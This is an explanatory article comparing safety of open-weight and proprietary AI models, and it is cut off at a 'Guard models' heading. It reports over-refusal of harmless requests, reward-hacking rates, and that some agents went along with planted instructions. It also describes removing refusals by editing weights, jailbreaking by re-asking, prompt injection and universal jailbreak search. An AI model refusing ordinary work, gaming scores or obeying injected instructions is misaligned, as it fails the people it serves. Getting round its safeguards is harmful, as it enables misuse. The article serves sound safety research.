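# Safety scaffolding and the safety gap between open-weight and frontier models

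## Open weights, proprietary models and the safety layers around them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A proprietary frontier model is a leading model that outsiders can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known outside China as Z.ai), is open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude models are proprietary. Some companies release both kinds. OpenAI, for example, sells access to GPT-5.5 and gives away the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b.

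Open-weight models tend to be cheaper to run than proprietary models, somewhat less capable, and worse on safety tests. Operators can try to make up for the weaker safety with safety scaffolding, which consists of checks and instructions placed around a model at run time to prevent harmful behaviour without retraining it. Whether that works depends a good deal on whether one measures the model or the whole system around it, and on who controls that system.

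### Weights, refusals and deployed systems

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, the function assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Training sets the weights, which can then be stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without further contact with the developer. A licence may forbid certain uses, but nothing in the file enforces it.

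After its main training, a model will answer more or less anything, so developers add refusal training, which trains it further on examples of declining harmful requests. This shifts the weights so that a refusal becomes the likely response, but it does not reliably erase what the model knows about the forbidden subject. Because the refusals are encoded in the weights, anyone who can edit the weights can alter the refusals too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for someone who holds the weights. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3 using "abliteration", an edit to the weights that suppresses refusals, and that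 the altered model still performed most of its normal tasks.

The bare model is the weights alone, with whatever refusal training they contain. Users normally meet a deployed system, which combines the model with safety layers, tools and monitoring. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting of some 45 researchers and practitioners, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) treat safety as a property of the system at least as much as of the model. They also point out that most closed models that developers reach through an API (an interface for sending requests from one program to another) come with some protection built in, such as filters on inputs and outputs, while a developer who starts from downloaded weights has to find and assemble those parts. So a test that sends the same prompts to a proprietary API and to a freshly downloaded model may well be comparing a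 deployed system with a bare model.

### One request, two routes

Suppose someone asks for a working program that exploits a known flaw in a hospital's remote-access software.

On a proprietary service, a request goes through a series of checks. The provider can ask who the customer is and refuse them service. It can put standing instructions before the user's text, telling the model what not to help with. It can run a guard model, a separate model that classifies the request as allowed or not, before the main model sees it. The main model may then refuse because of its training. If it complies, a second filter can check the answer and block it. Someone reviewing the logs can later notice a pattern and close the account. Users can try to get past a check by rewording the request, which is called a jailbreak, but only the provider can switch the check off. A company that builds an application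 on the service can add its own checks but ordinarily cannot remove the provider's.

The provider can also change or withdraw the model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found an update excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm.

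A person who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can remove or bypass every safeguard around it. Nobody checks who they are, and no provider reviews the logs. They can write their own system prompt or leave it blank. Requests and answers are filtered only if the user installs a guard model. Casper and colleagues consider such filters well worth releasing with the weights, but note that users can trivially disable them. The only safeguard that comes with the model itself is its refusal training, which users can get around by rewording the request or remove by editing the weights. The developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues count more than three million downloads a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

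Much open-weight use follows neither route exactly. A bank may run an open-weight model for its staff, or an inference host (a company that runs such models on its own servers and sells access) may serve it to the public. The bank or host then takes on the proprietary provider's role. It chooses the filters, keeps the logs and can close accounts. A bank employee cannot switch off the bank's guard model, but can download the same weights at home and use them without anyone else controlling the safeguards.

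### Safety scaffolds and agent scaffolds

"Scaffold" has another common use in AI, which has little to do with safety. A language model on its own only produces text. An agent scaffold is software that lets it plan, call tools or hand work to other models, so it can run a command, read the result and decide what to try next. AISI's hardest cyber tests need this kind of loop, and a scaffold built to attack networks makes a model more dangerous. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network, a model has to work through 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

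Agent scaffolding and safety layers can overlap. If a scaffold holds every command that deletes files until a human approves it, that approval step is a safety layer, but the planning loop around it is not. "Scaffolding" in a report that "scaffolding improved the model" could therefore mean the safety layer, the rest of the scaffold, or both.

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in the safety of open-weight models, and none of them concerns safety scaffolding. They include only safeguards that apply to open-weight releases and that users cannot trivially disable, which excludes run-time filters. This exclusion does not show whether a filter is useful to a hospital or bank that wants to keep it on.

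### What the safety numbers count

Three measures recur in the literature. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking harmless requests, and is usually given as a share of the harmless requests in a test.

A low attack success rate is meaningful only alongside an over-refusal rate for the same system at the same settings. A program that replies "I can't help with that" to everything has an attack success rate of zero, which is better than any useful model is likely to get, but it also refuses every harmless request, so its over-refusal rate is 100%. Any safety layer can move some way towards this extreme by blocking more requests.

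A low refusal rate can also mislead, because the damage a model can do depends on its ability as well as its willingness to try. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multistage hacking scenarios in simulated networks. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model refused none of them but completed only three at least once. A weak model that never refuses may do little damage, but the same refusal rate is more worrying in a more capable model.

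When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, declined some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. If a model refuses a given request with probability *r*, and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries gets through is 1 − *r*^*k*. For a model that refuses 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of five tries gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real tries are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why any attack success rate has to be reported with the number of attempts. It also shows why a fixed list of prompts, each sent once, is a less demanding test than an attacker who changes approach after every failure.

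*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against "safeguarded" Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so an independent replication would be welcome. Anthropic also runs classifiers that block advanced offensive cyber requests to Claude, so some of the difference may come from the classifiers rather than the weights.

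### Two gaps with one name

People use "the safety gap" for two quantities. One is the open-closed safety gap, the difference in measured safety between open-weight and proprietary models or systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes this gap in its title. The other is the safeguard-removal gap, the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

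An example with invented figures separates them. A company runs an open-weight model for its customers. On a set of harmful prompts the bare model has an attack success rate of 60%, against 5% for a proprietary service. The company adds a guard model and its own system drops to 5%. On those prompts the open-closed safety gap has gone from 55 points to nothing. Meanwhile the weights are still on a public download site. With its refusal training intact, the downloaded model completes one of thirteen attack scenarios before it balks; once someone has stripped the refusals out, it completes three. The safeguard-removal gap is two scenarios, and it was two scenarios before the company bought its guard model. (If one counts the guard model among the safeguards, the gap actually widens. The protected system might complete none, and the stripped model still completes three.)

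A small safeguard-removal gap is not good news in itself, because the model may already provide the dangerous capability with its safeguards in place. GLM-5.3 refused nothing in Irregular's scenarios, so removing its safeguards would presumably have gained an attacker very little there. It would help if the stripped model itself scored lower on dangerous capabilities, for instance because the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues put research on that approach first on their list.

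### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are close enough behind frontier models that operators have reason to add safeguards to them and attackers have reason to remove those safeguards.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had previously found a three-month gap for January 2023 to October 2025.

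"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of statistical resamplings. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in April 2026 with a point score of 151.6. That is above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so closed models had passed that score at least five months earlier.

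Cyber capability matters more than average capability for questions of misuse. In July 2026, AISI directly compared the cyber capabilities of open-weight and frontier models and found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months it had measured internally for models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks graded from novice to expert, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. The upper figure comes from long simulated attacks. On one of these, "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model that stalls halfway may lack either hacking skill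 or the ability to sustain a long plan. It also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

By one measure, GLM-5.3, released in August, matched part of that jump within months. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a benchmark of browser flaws, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a broader index and finds a longer lag, with GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The lag varies across other skills too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports, among other results, a lag of about seven months on reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

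*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurement of the lag, from 3 December 2026. It counts the days until an open-weight model reaches a score that a proprietary model already had. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The lag may soon grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* mentions an estimate of nine months for Chinese models, on the grounds that their developers are losing access to rented chips and that American companies have made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

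Most of the known biases make these estimates of the lag too short. Epoch notes that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and that closed labs do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it acknowledges that faulty hosting of the open-weight models may exaggerate the gap on private benchmarks. A lag of four to seven months, possibly more, seems a fair estimate for 2026. AISI regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

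All these figures compare what models can do, which is not always what the public can get from them. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the browser benchmark, it scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* explains that the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3 helped with exploit development without refusing. Someone asking for the hospital exploit might therefore get further with Kimi K3 than with the public version of a much stronger model.

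## How large the safety gap is, and whether it lies in the weights

Estimates of the open-closed safety gap run from about one point out of 100 to about 90. The lowest comes from well-known public tests with fixed prompts. The highest comes from comparing the best proprietary model with the worst open-weight one when an attacker gets 15 tries at each. Most results fall in between and favour the proprietary models, so the gap is probably real. Its cause is less clear, because in several of these tests the proprietary model had whatever protection its provider had put around it, while the open-weight model had little or none.

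### Robots and agents

The comparison with the most models concerns hospital robots. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient room and gave each 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore a sounding emergency alarm or to stand in front of a nurse so that she cannot reach a patient. The model could refuse or reply with commands for the robot, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones.

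The two groups differ in more than whether the weights are open. The open-weight group includes models as small as 0.6 billion parameters and 14 models that developers had further trained for medicine. The proprietary group is mostly recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Among the open-weight models, a release date one standard deviation later was associated with a violation rate about 13 points lower, and a size one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) with a rate about 10 points lower. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, broke the rules 93.3% of the time. A hospital that picks a large, recent open-weight model should therefore expect a violation rate below 72.8%.

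Age does not explain the whole difference. Nakao and Takemoto plotted violation rates against release dates and got two roughly parallel lines, with the proprietary models lower throughout. They had parameter counts only for the open-weight models, so they could not make the same comparison for size. Indiscriminate refusal does not explain the difference either. On 270 harmless versions of the same instructions, the over-refusal rate averaged 11.9% and had no clear relation to the violation rate across the 72 models. There were exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions.

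Nakao and Takemoto ran the open-weight models on their own machines and reached the proprietary ones through their providers' APIs, so the providers' filters could account for some of the gap. Training probably accounts for most of it, because a filter that looks for weapons or hacking is unlikely to block an order to stand in a nurse's way. A reminder to behave responsibly, about the simplest safety layer possible, lowered the average violation rate of the 17 worst models only from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also made one small medical model refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7%.

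Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in an email, web page or document that it reads. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, included this attack in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, attackers with 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

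These rates cover fifteen attempts, so they are higher than the chance that any single attempt succeeds. If the attempts were independent, 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attempt, 64.7% to about 7%, and 2.3% to about 0.15%. These rough figures suggest that an office assistant running on Kimi K3.1 Pro would ignore most planted instructions, but that an attacker who could send many emails would soon get through.

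The tracker's results are more mixed for reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports even higher rates for two closed models, Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). Google, which has the best model on prompt injection, therefore also has a model that does worse on reward hacking than any from the open-weight developers.

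Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told TechCrunch that a company hosting an open-weight model itself will want to know that "by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". It makes sense for the tracker to test the bare model for such a company, which has not yet added anything to it.

### The same model in a different scaffold

An agent's results also depend on its scaffold. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and scaffold in simulated copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. In a direct attack, the user tries to make the agent do harm. In an indirect attack, the user is honest and a third party plants the malicious instructions. An attack counts as successful only if the harm happens in the simulation, for example if the money leaves the account.

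| Agent scaffold | Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
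| OpenAI Agents SDK | gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

The three OpenClaw rows compare models in the same scaffold. Direct attacks there had a success rate 21 percentage points higher against DeepSeek V4-Pro than against GPT-5.2, and about 31 points higher than against GPT-5.5. For indirect attacks, DeepSeek's rate was only 6 points higher than GPT-5.2's. The highest indirect-attack rate in the table was for Gemini 3 Pro, a proprietary model tested in a different scaffold.

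Changing GPT-5.2's scaffold affected the success rate of direct attacks about as much as changing the model did. Replacing OpenAI's own scaffold with OpenClaw cut that rate from 58.8% to 38.6%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell by only two percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on the scaffold for most of the agents they tested.

That conclusion may be too strong because of how the researchers developed the attacks. They refined each attack, over as many as ten rounds, until it worked on GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's scaffold, then used the same attacks on everything else. GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's scaffold is very close to the system the attacks were refined on. Some of OpenClaw's advantage could arise because attacks fitted to one scaffold work less well in another. The attacks also probably suited GPT-5.2 better than DeepSeek, so attacks tailored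 to DeepSeek could well have produced a wider gap.

These rates can also make a weak model look safe, as the gpt-oss-120b row shows. Indirect attacks succeeded against it less often than against most of the proprietary models, but it also completed only 36.2% of harmless tasks and none of the travel bookings. Chen and colleagues found that it went along with most attacks but often failed to finish them. A more capable model that went along with attacks as often would have scored much worse.

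When the testers stated the same malicious goals outright, without an optimised attack, almost all the agents refused almost every time. Testing with a plain list of harmful requests would therefore have shown hardly any gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5.

### Fixed and adaptive tests of the same four models

Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares the three open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8, first on published benchmarks and then against an attacker that adapts. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study from Superagent, which sells guardrails (its word for add-on safety layers).

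The benchmarks score five dimensions from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and Superagent averaged them with equal weight. Claude scored 94.95, Kimi K2.6 93.77, Nemotron 3 Ultra 93.55 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 78.90. Almost all of the difference between Claude and Kimi comes from data protection, which tests whether an attacker can extract a system prompt or personal details. Superagent ran each model only once, so it has no estimate of how much the scores vary between runs, and the 1.2-point gap between Claude and Kimi could easily be noise.

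In the adaptive stage, an automated attacker built on GLM-5.2 started from each model's weakest benchmark results, invented its own attacks and changed approach after each failure. An attack counted as a success only if it worked again on a second run, then passed a review to screen out false positives and a check that it was worth reporting. The adaptive score is the share of attack ideas that failed. In the table, the benchmark score comes before each arrow and the adaptive score after it.

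| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 98.5 → 91.7 | 98.1 → 50.0 | 98.0 → 33.3 | 84.4 → 25.0 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 100.0 → 91.7 | 100.0 → 58.3 | 99.5 → 83.3 | 93.5 → 25.0 |
| Resisting prompt injection | 100.0 → 75.0 | 99.8 → 40.0 | 99.4 → 8.3 | 59.0 → 58.3 |
| Protecting data | 80.5 → 100.0 | 74.2 → 50.0 | 75.2 → 64.3 | 62.2 → 8.3 |
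| Keeping to the facts in a source | 95.9 → 91.7 | 96.7 → 92.3 | 95.6 → 61.5 | 95.4 → 60.0 |
| Average | 94.95 → 90.0 | 93.77 → 58.1 | 93.55 → 50.2 | 78.90 → 35.3 |
| Attack ideas that worked | 6 of 60 | 27 of 64 | 31 of 63 | 40 of 63 |

Kimi's disadvantage grew from about 1 point to 32. Most cells contain only around 12 attack ideas, so one success more or less changes a cell's score by about 8 points. Nemotron's jailbreak score of 83.3 and Claude's 91.7 reflect two successful attacks and one, which isn't evidence that either model is safer. The totals are more informative. If the attack ideas are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the success rate is roughly 5% to 20% against Claude and 31% to 54% against Kimi. They were not really independent, because the attacker chose each one based on earlier results, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance alone.

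Superagent puts most weight on how far each model's scores fell between the two stages, but this comparison is less reliable. It claims that the open-weight models fell far more than Claude "across every dimension", which its own figures contradict. On prompt injection, Claude fell by 25 points and DeepSeek by less than one. On keeping to the facts in a source, Kimi and Claude each fell by about 4. Claude's data protection score rose by almost 20 points, presumably not because harder attacks made it safer. The two stages used different attacks and different ways of counting, so the change in a model's score between them does not mean much. Comparing the models within the adaptive stage is better, and Claude still comes out well ahead there.

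Part of that lead depends on Superagent's decision to count forbidden material in a model's reasoning trace as a failure, even when the visible answer was harmless. The trace is text in which many models now work through a problem before answering. In one test, Superagent gave DeepSeek a secret to protect. DeepSeek's answer contained only a harmless status message, but its trace repeated the secret in full. The instructions had forbidden DeepSeek to reveal the secret "in your final answer", so it arguably followed them. Superagent considers that wording realistic for an operator.

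Such a leak can do harm only if the deployed system shows the trace to users or lets other software read it. An operator can prevent that harm by discarding the trace, without changing the weights. Ubicloud's study does not separate the failures that appeared only in the trace from the rest, so we can't tell how much of the gap an operator could remove by hiding the trace.

### Were the guardrails responsible?

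Superagent says the gap is "mostly the guardrails". On this view, anyone who calls Claude through Anthropic's API gets the weights plus a mature set of filters, whereas the open-weight models in the study had almost none. Adding a good filter layer to an open-weight model should therefore remove most of the difference. Superagent sells such layers, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation.

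The study did not test whether the safety gap comes from the guardrail layer rather than the weights. Superagent never added a layer to Kimi, Nemotron or DeepSeek, and could not remove Anthropic's layer from Claude. Superagent calls this explanation an interpretation, but later says less carefully that most of the safety comes from the guardrail layer.

The scoring rules make the explanation harder to believe. In both stages, Superagent gave no credit for blocks by the provider, because a block is not a refusal by the model. On the benchmarks, it excluded any prompt that a provider stopped before the model saw it. (Moonshot's service stopped three prompts to Kimi, so the open-weight side also had some outside protection.) If Superagent applied the rule consistently, blocks on incoming prompts, probably the most familiar kind of guardrail, cannot account for Claude's lead. Protections that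 the testers could not recognise from outside, such as hidden instructions or a filter that silently altered an answer, might still have contributed.

There is also some direct evidence that part of the safe behaviour came from Claude itself. When a document contained hidden instructions to reveal a credential, Claude noted the injection attempt in its reasoning trace, disregarded it, and warned the user in its answer. A filter that blocks requests or answers would not produce this behaviour. Anthropic could conceivably have prompted it with an added instruction, but training seems the more natural explanation.

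The best evidence for Superagent's guardrail explanation comes from Anthropic, which reported that its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of input and output filters, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in its own tests. But those tests covered jailbreaks for harmful content, while three of Superagent's five dimensions cover planted instructions, secrets and faithfulness to a source. Claude had no confirmed failures in data protection, where DeepSeek had 11 out of 12, and a filter for dangerous chemistry would do little to produce that result. Guardrails plausibly explain some of the gap on harmful requests and jailbreaks, but the study gives little reason to think they explain the rest.

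### What a proprietary score includes

Take again the invented company whose bare open-weight model has an attack success rate of 60%, against 5% for a proprietary service. To divide that 55-point gap between weights and layer, one needs the attack success rate of the proprietary model with its layer removed. Call the bare open-weight rate *O*, the bare proprietary rate *P* and the rate for the full proprietary service *S*. Then

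*O* − *S* = (*O* − *P*) + (*P* − *S*).

The first bracket is the difference between the weights, and the second is the effect of the provider's layer. If *P* is 40%, the weights account for 20 points and the layer for 35. If *P* is 10%, the weights account for 50 points and the layer for 5. Outside testers usually know *O* and *S*, but only the provider can easily measure *P*.

The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, deliberately compares *O* with *S*. Its testers reach proprietary models through the developers' own services and run open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker could use each model in that way (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index, launched on 1 December 2026, combines four public evaluations with the company's own adversarial one. It covers only harms that almost everyone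 condemns, in areas such as child safety, self-harm and offensive hacking, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context. Models must also answer harmless requests of the same type. The score gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, but a model cannot reach the top by refusing everything.

This design is reasonable for finding out which model would be more useful to a criminal, who has no reason to install a guard model. It is less helpful to a bank that plans to run an open-weight model behind filters. The bank needs to know that model's attack success rate with the filters on, and none of *O*, *P* and *S* gives it. The bank also cannot assume that a layer that lowers a proprietary model's attack success rate by 35 points will do the same for the open-weight model, because the layer might catch exactly the requests that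 the open-weight model already refuses.

A benchmark of biology questions offers some indirect evidence about the second bracket. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) compared 19 models on 141 research prompts that kept the type of task the same while varying the biological risk from benign to borderline to dual-use (useful for both research and harm). The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same prompts. In a conference abstract on the same benchmark, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic report that access through Anthropic's API strongly predicted refusal, with an odds ratio of 21. If other providers' models refused 20% of the prompts, that ratio would put Anthropic's at about 84%. The developer's home jurisdiction did not predict refusal.

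Brkic and colleagues attribute the Anthropic effect to the access path more than to the weights, because 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals received the same reason code, for safety policy. They think this looks more like a few stock replies than case-by-case decisions by the model. That is suggestive, but a model can also learn to decline a whole subject in one standard way, which would produce the same code. The odds ratio is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 78 after adjusting for similarity between answers from the same model. A firmer test would send the same prompts to the same weights through two access paths, only one of which has the filters.

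Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at telling risky prompts from safe ones. Weidener and Brkić measured how well each model separated the risk levels using Youden's J, which is the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of safe prompts it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of the risky prompts and 10% of the safe ones has a J of 0.8, and one that refuses everything has a J of zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting dual-use requests. The additional requests it refused seem to have been ordinary questions from biologists. In one part of the analysis, half of the models hedged on dual-use prompts and then helped anyway, which a count of refusals does not capture.

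### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic sells two products that would allow something close to the comparison RefusalBench lacks. According to Ubicloud, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 comes with Anthropic's safety layer, while Mythos 5 comes without those safeguards and is for vetted users in cyber security and biology. Any difference in how they respond to the same request under the same settings should therefore come from the layer. Running the same set of attacks on both would give *P* and *S* for a frontier model. Ubicloud's study does not report such results, so for now the pair shows that the safety of the product can differ from the safety of the weights, but not by how much.

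The layer also had drawbacks. According to Ubicloud's study, Fable 5 initially refused the prompt "hello" and flagged the word "cancer". Another safeguard made some answers worse without telling users, until Anthropic withdrew it and apologised. Anthropic was offering the same weights to other customers without those restrictions.

Fable 5's filter can change which model answers. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, a study of the consumer version soon after its release, describes a classifier that examined each prompt and sent flagged ones to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Sometimes a safety interruption stopped Fable 5 partway through an answer. The study counts fallbacks and interruptions separately from refusals, in which no model gives a substantive answer. A benchmark that records only whether the user got a harmful answer would attribute a fallback reply to Fable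 5, even though Opus 4.8 wrote it.

A user of Anthropic's service has no reason to care which component produced a refusal, so *S* is the number to look at for them. The distinction matters to someone deciding whether to build on an open-weight model. If the gap comes mainly from the layer, a deployer might be able to buy or build a similar one, but if it comes from training, they would have to retrain the model or find some way for a layer to compensate.

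### Proprietary models against one another

The size of the gap also depends on which proprietary model is used for comparison. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, ran the same set of attacks against flagship models from four companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields (chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and hacking). They tried 1,000 attacks assembled at random from known components and 500 that an experienced tester had put together.

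| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, gives the $14,000 figure as a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by this method, if one exists. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for hacking alone cost even less, at $24. These are the costs of searching with FAR.AI's toolkit, and someone who already knows a working attack would pay far less. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, so an experienced attacker would hardly need to search for one on that model.

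The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Timm and colleagues used automated evaluators to classify each attack as a success or a failure, and checked them against 600 responses that people had labelled. The evaluators wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. A jailbreak had to reach a 75% success rate to count, so one that worked on 90% of requests would, on average, appear to work on about 69% and be excluded. In biology the evaluators missed a third of real successes, so even a jailbreak that worked every time could fall short. The expert attacks included ten universal biological jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but this improvement may be smaller than it looks.

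The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not cover attacks that adjust to the target's replies, which tend to do best against strong defences. FAR.AI left these out because running them at this scale would have cost too much. It also tested only ordinary chat, not agents. The Fable 5 result applies to the protected product, not to Mythos 5, even though the two share weights.

FAR.AI attributes the strength of the best models to more than a year of investment in layered defences, and recommends that the weaker developers add similar ones. It did not test the models with those defences switched off, so this attribution has some of the same weakness as Superagent's. Its claim that the defences already exist is better supported, since two companies have products that resisted all 1,500 attacks. The safety gap for chemical weapons or hacking would be small if open-weight models were compared with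 Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI's leaderboard includes no open-weight models, but the researchers used several in their methods. They had a jailbroken DeepSeek V4-Pro write the first drafts of the harmful test requests. They also chose open-weight models to rate how dangerous the requests were, because the proprietary models frequently refused.

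## How add-on safety layers work

Anyone who runs an open-weight model and wants defences like those around Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol has to assemble them from parts, many of which are free to download. The parts differ mainly in what they inspect and when they can intervene. For example, a bank that runs an open-weight model for its staff can write rules into the model's instructions and use a second model to check requests and answers. If the model can act on the bank's systems, the bank can also check each action before it happens.

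### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest layer is a system prompt, a paragraph of text that the bank's software places before every conversation. The bank uses it to tell the model not to reveal customers' details or help with fraud. The model reads these rules along with the rest of its input, and no separate program checks whether it follows them. The rules make a refusal more likely, but how much depends on how well the developer trained the model to rank the operator's instructions above the user's.

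OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports test results for the company's open-weight models. In one test, the system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition, and the user tried to get it to say the phrase anyway. gpt-oss-120b followed the rule 78.0% of the time, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b 63.9%. They were better at protecting a password, succeeding 96.5% and 94.7% of the time, respectively.

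A rule that the model follows four times out of five will stop many careless users but not a persistent one. It also leaves no record when it fails, because nothing outside the model checks the answer against the rule. In the hospital-robot experiments, a reminder to behave responsibly lowered the average violation rate of the worst models by less than six percentage points.

### Guard models

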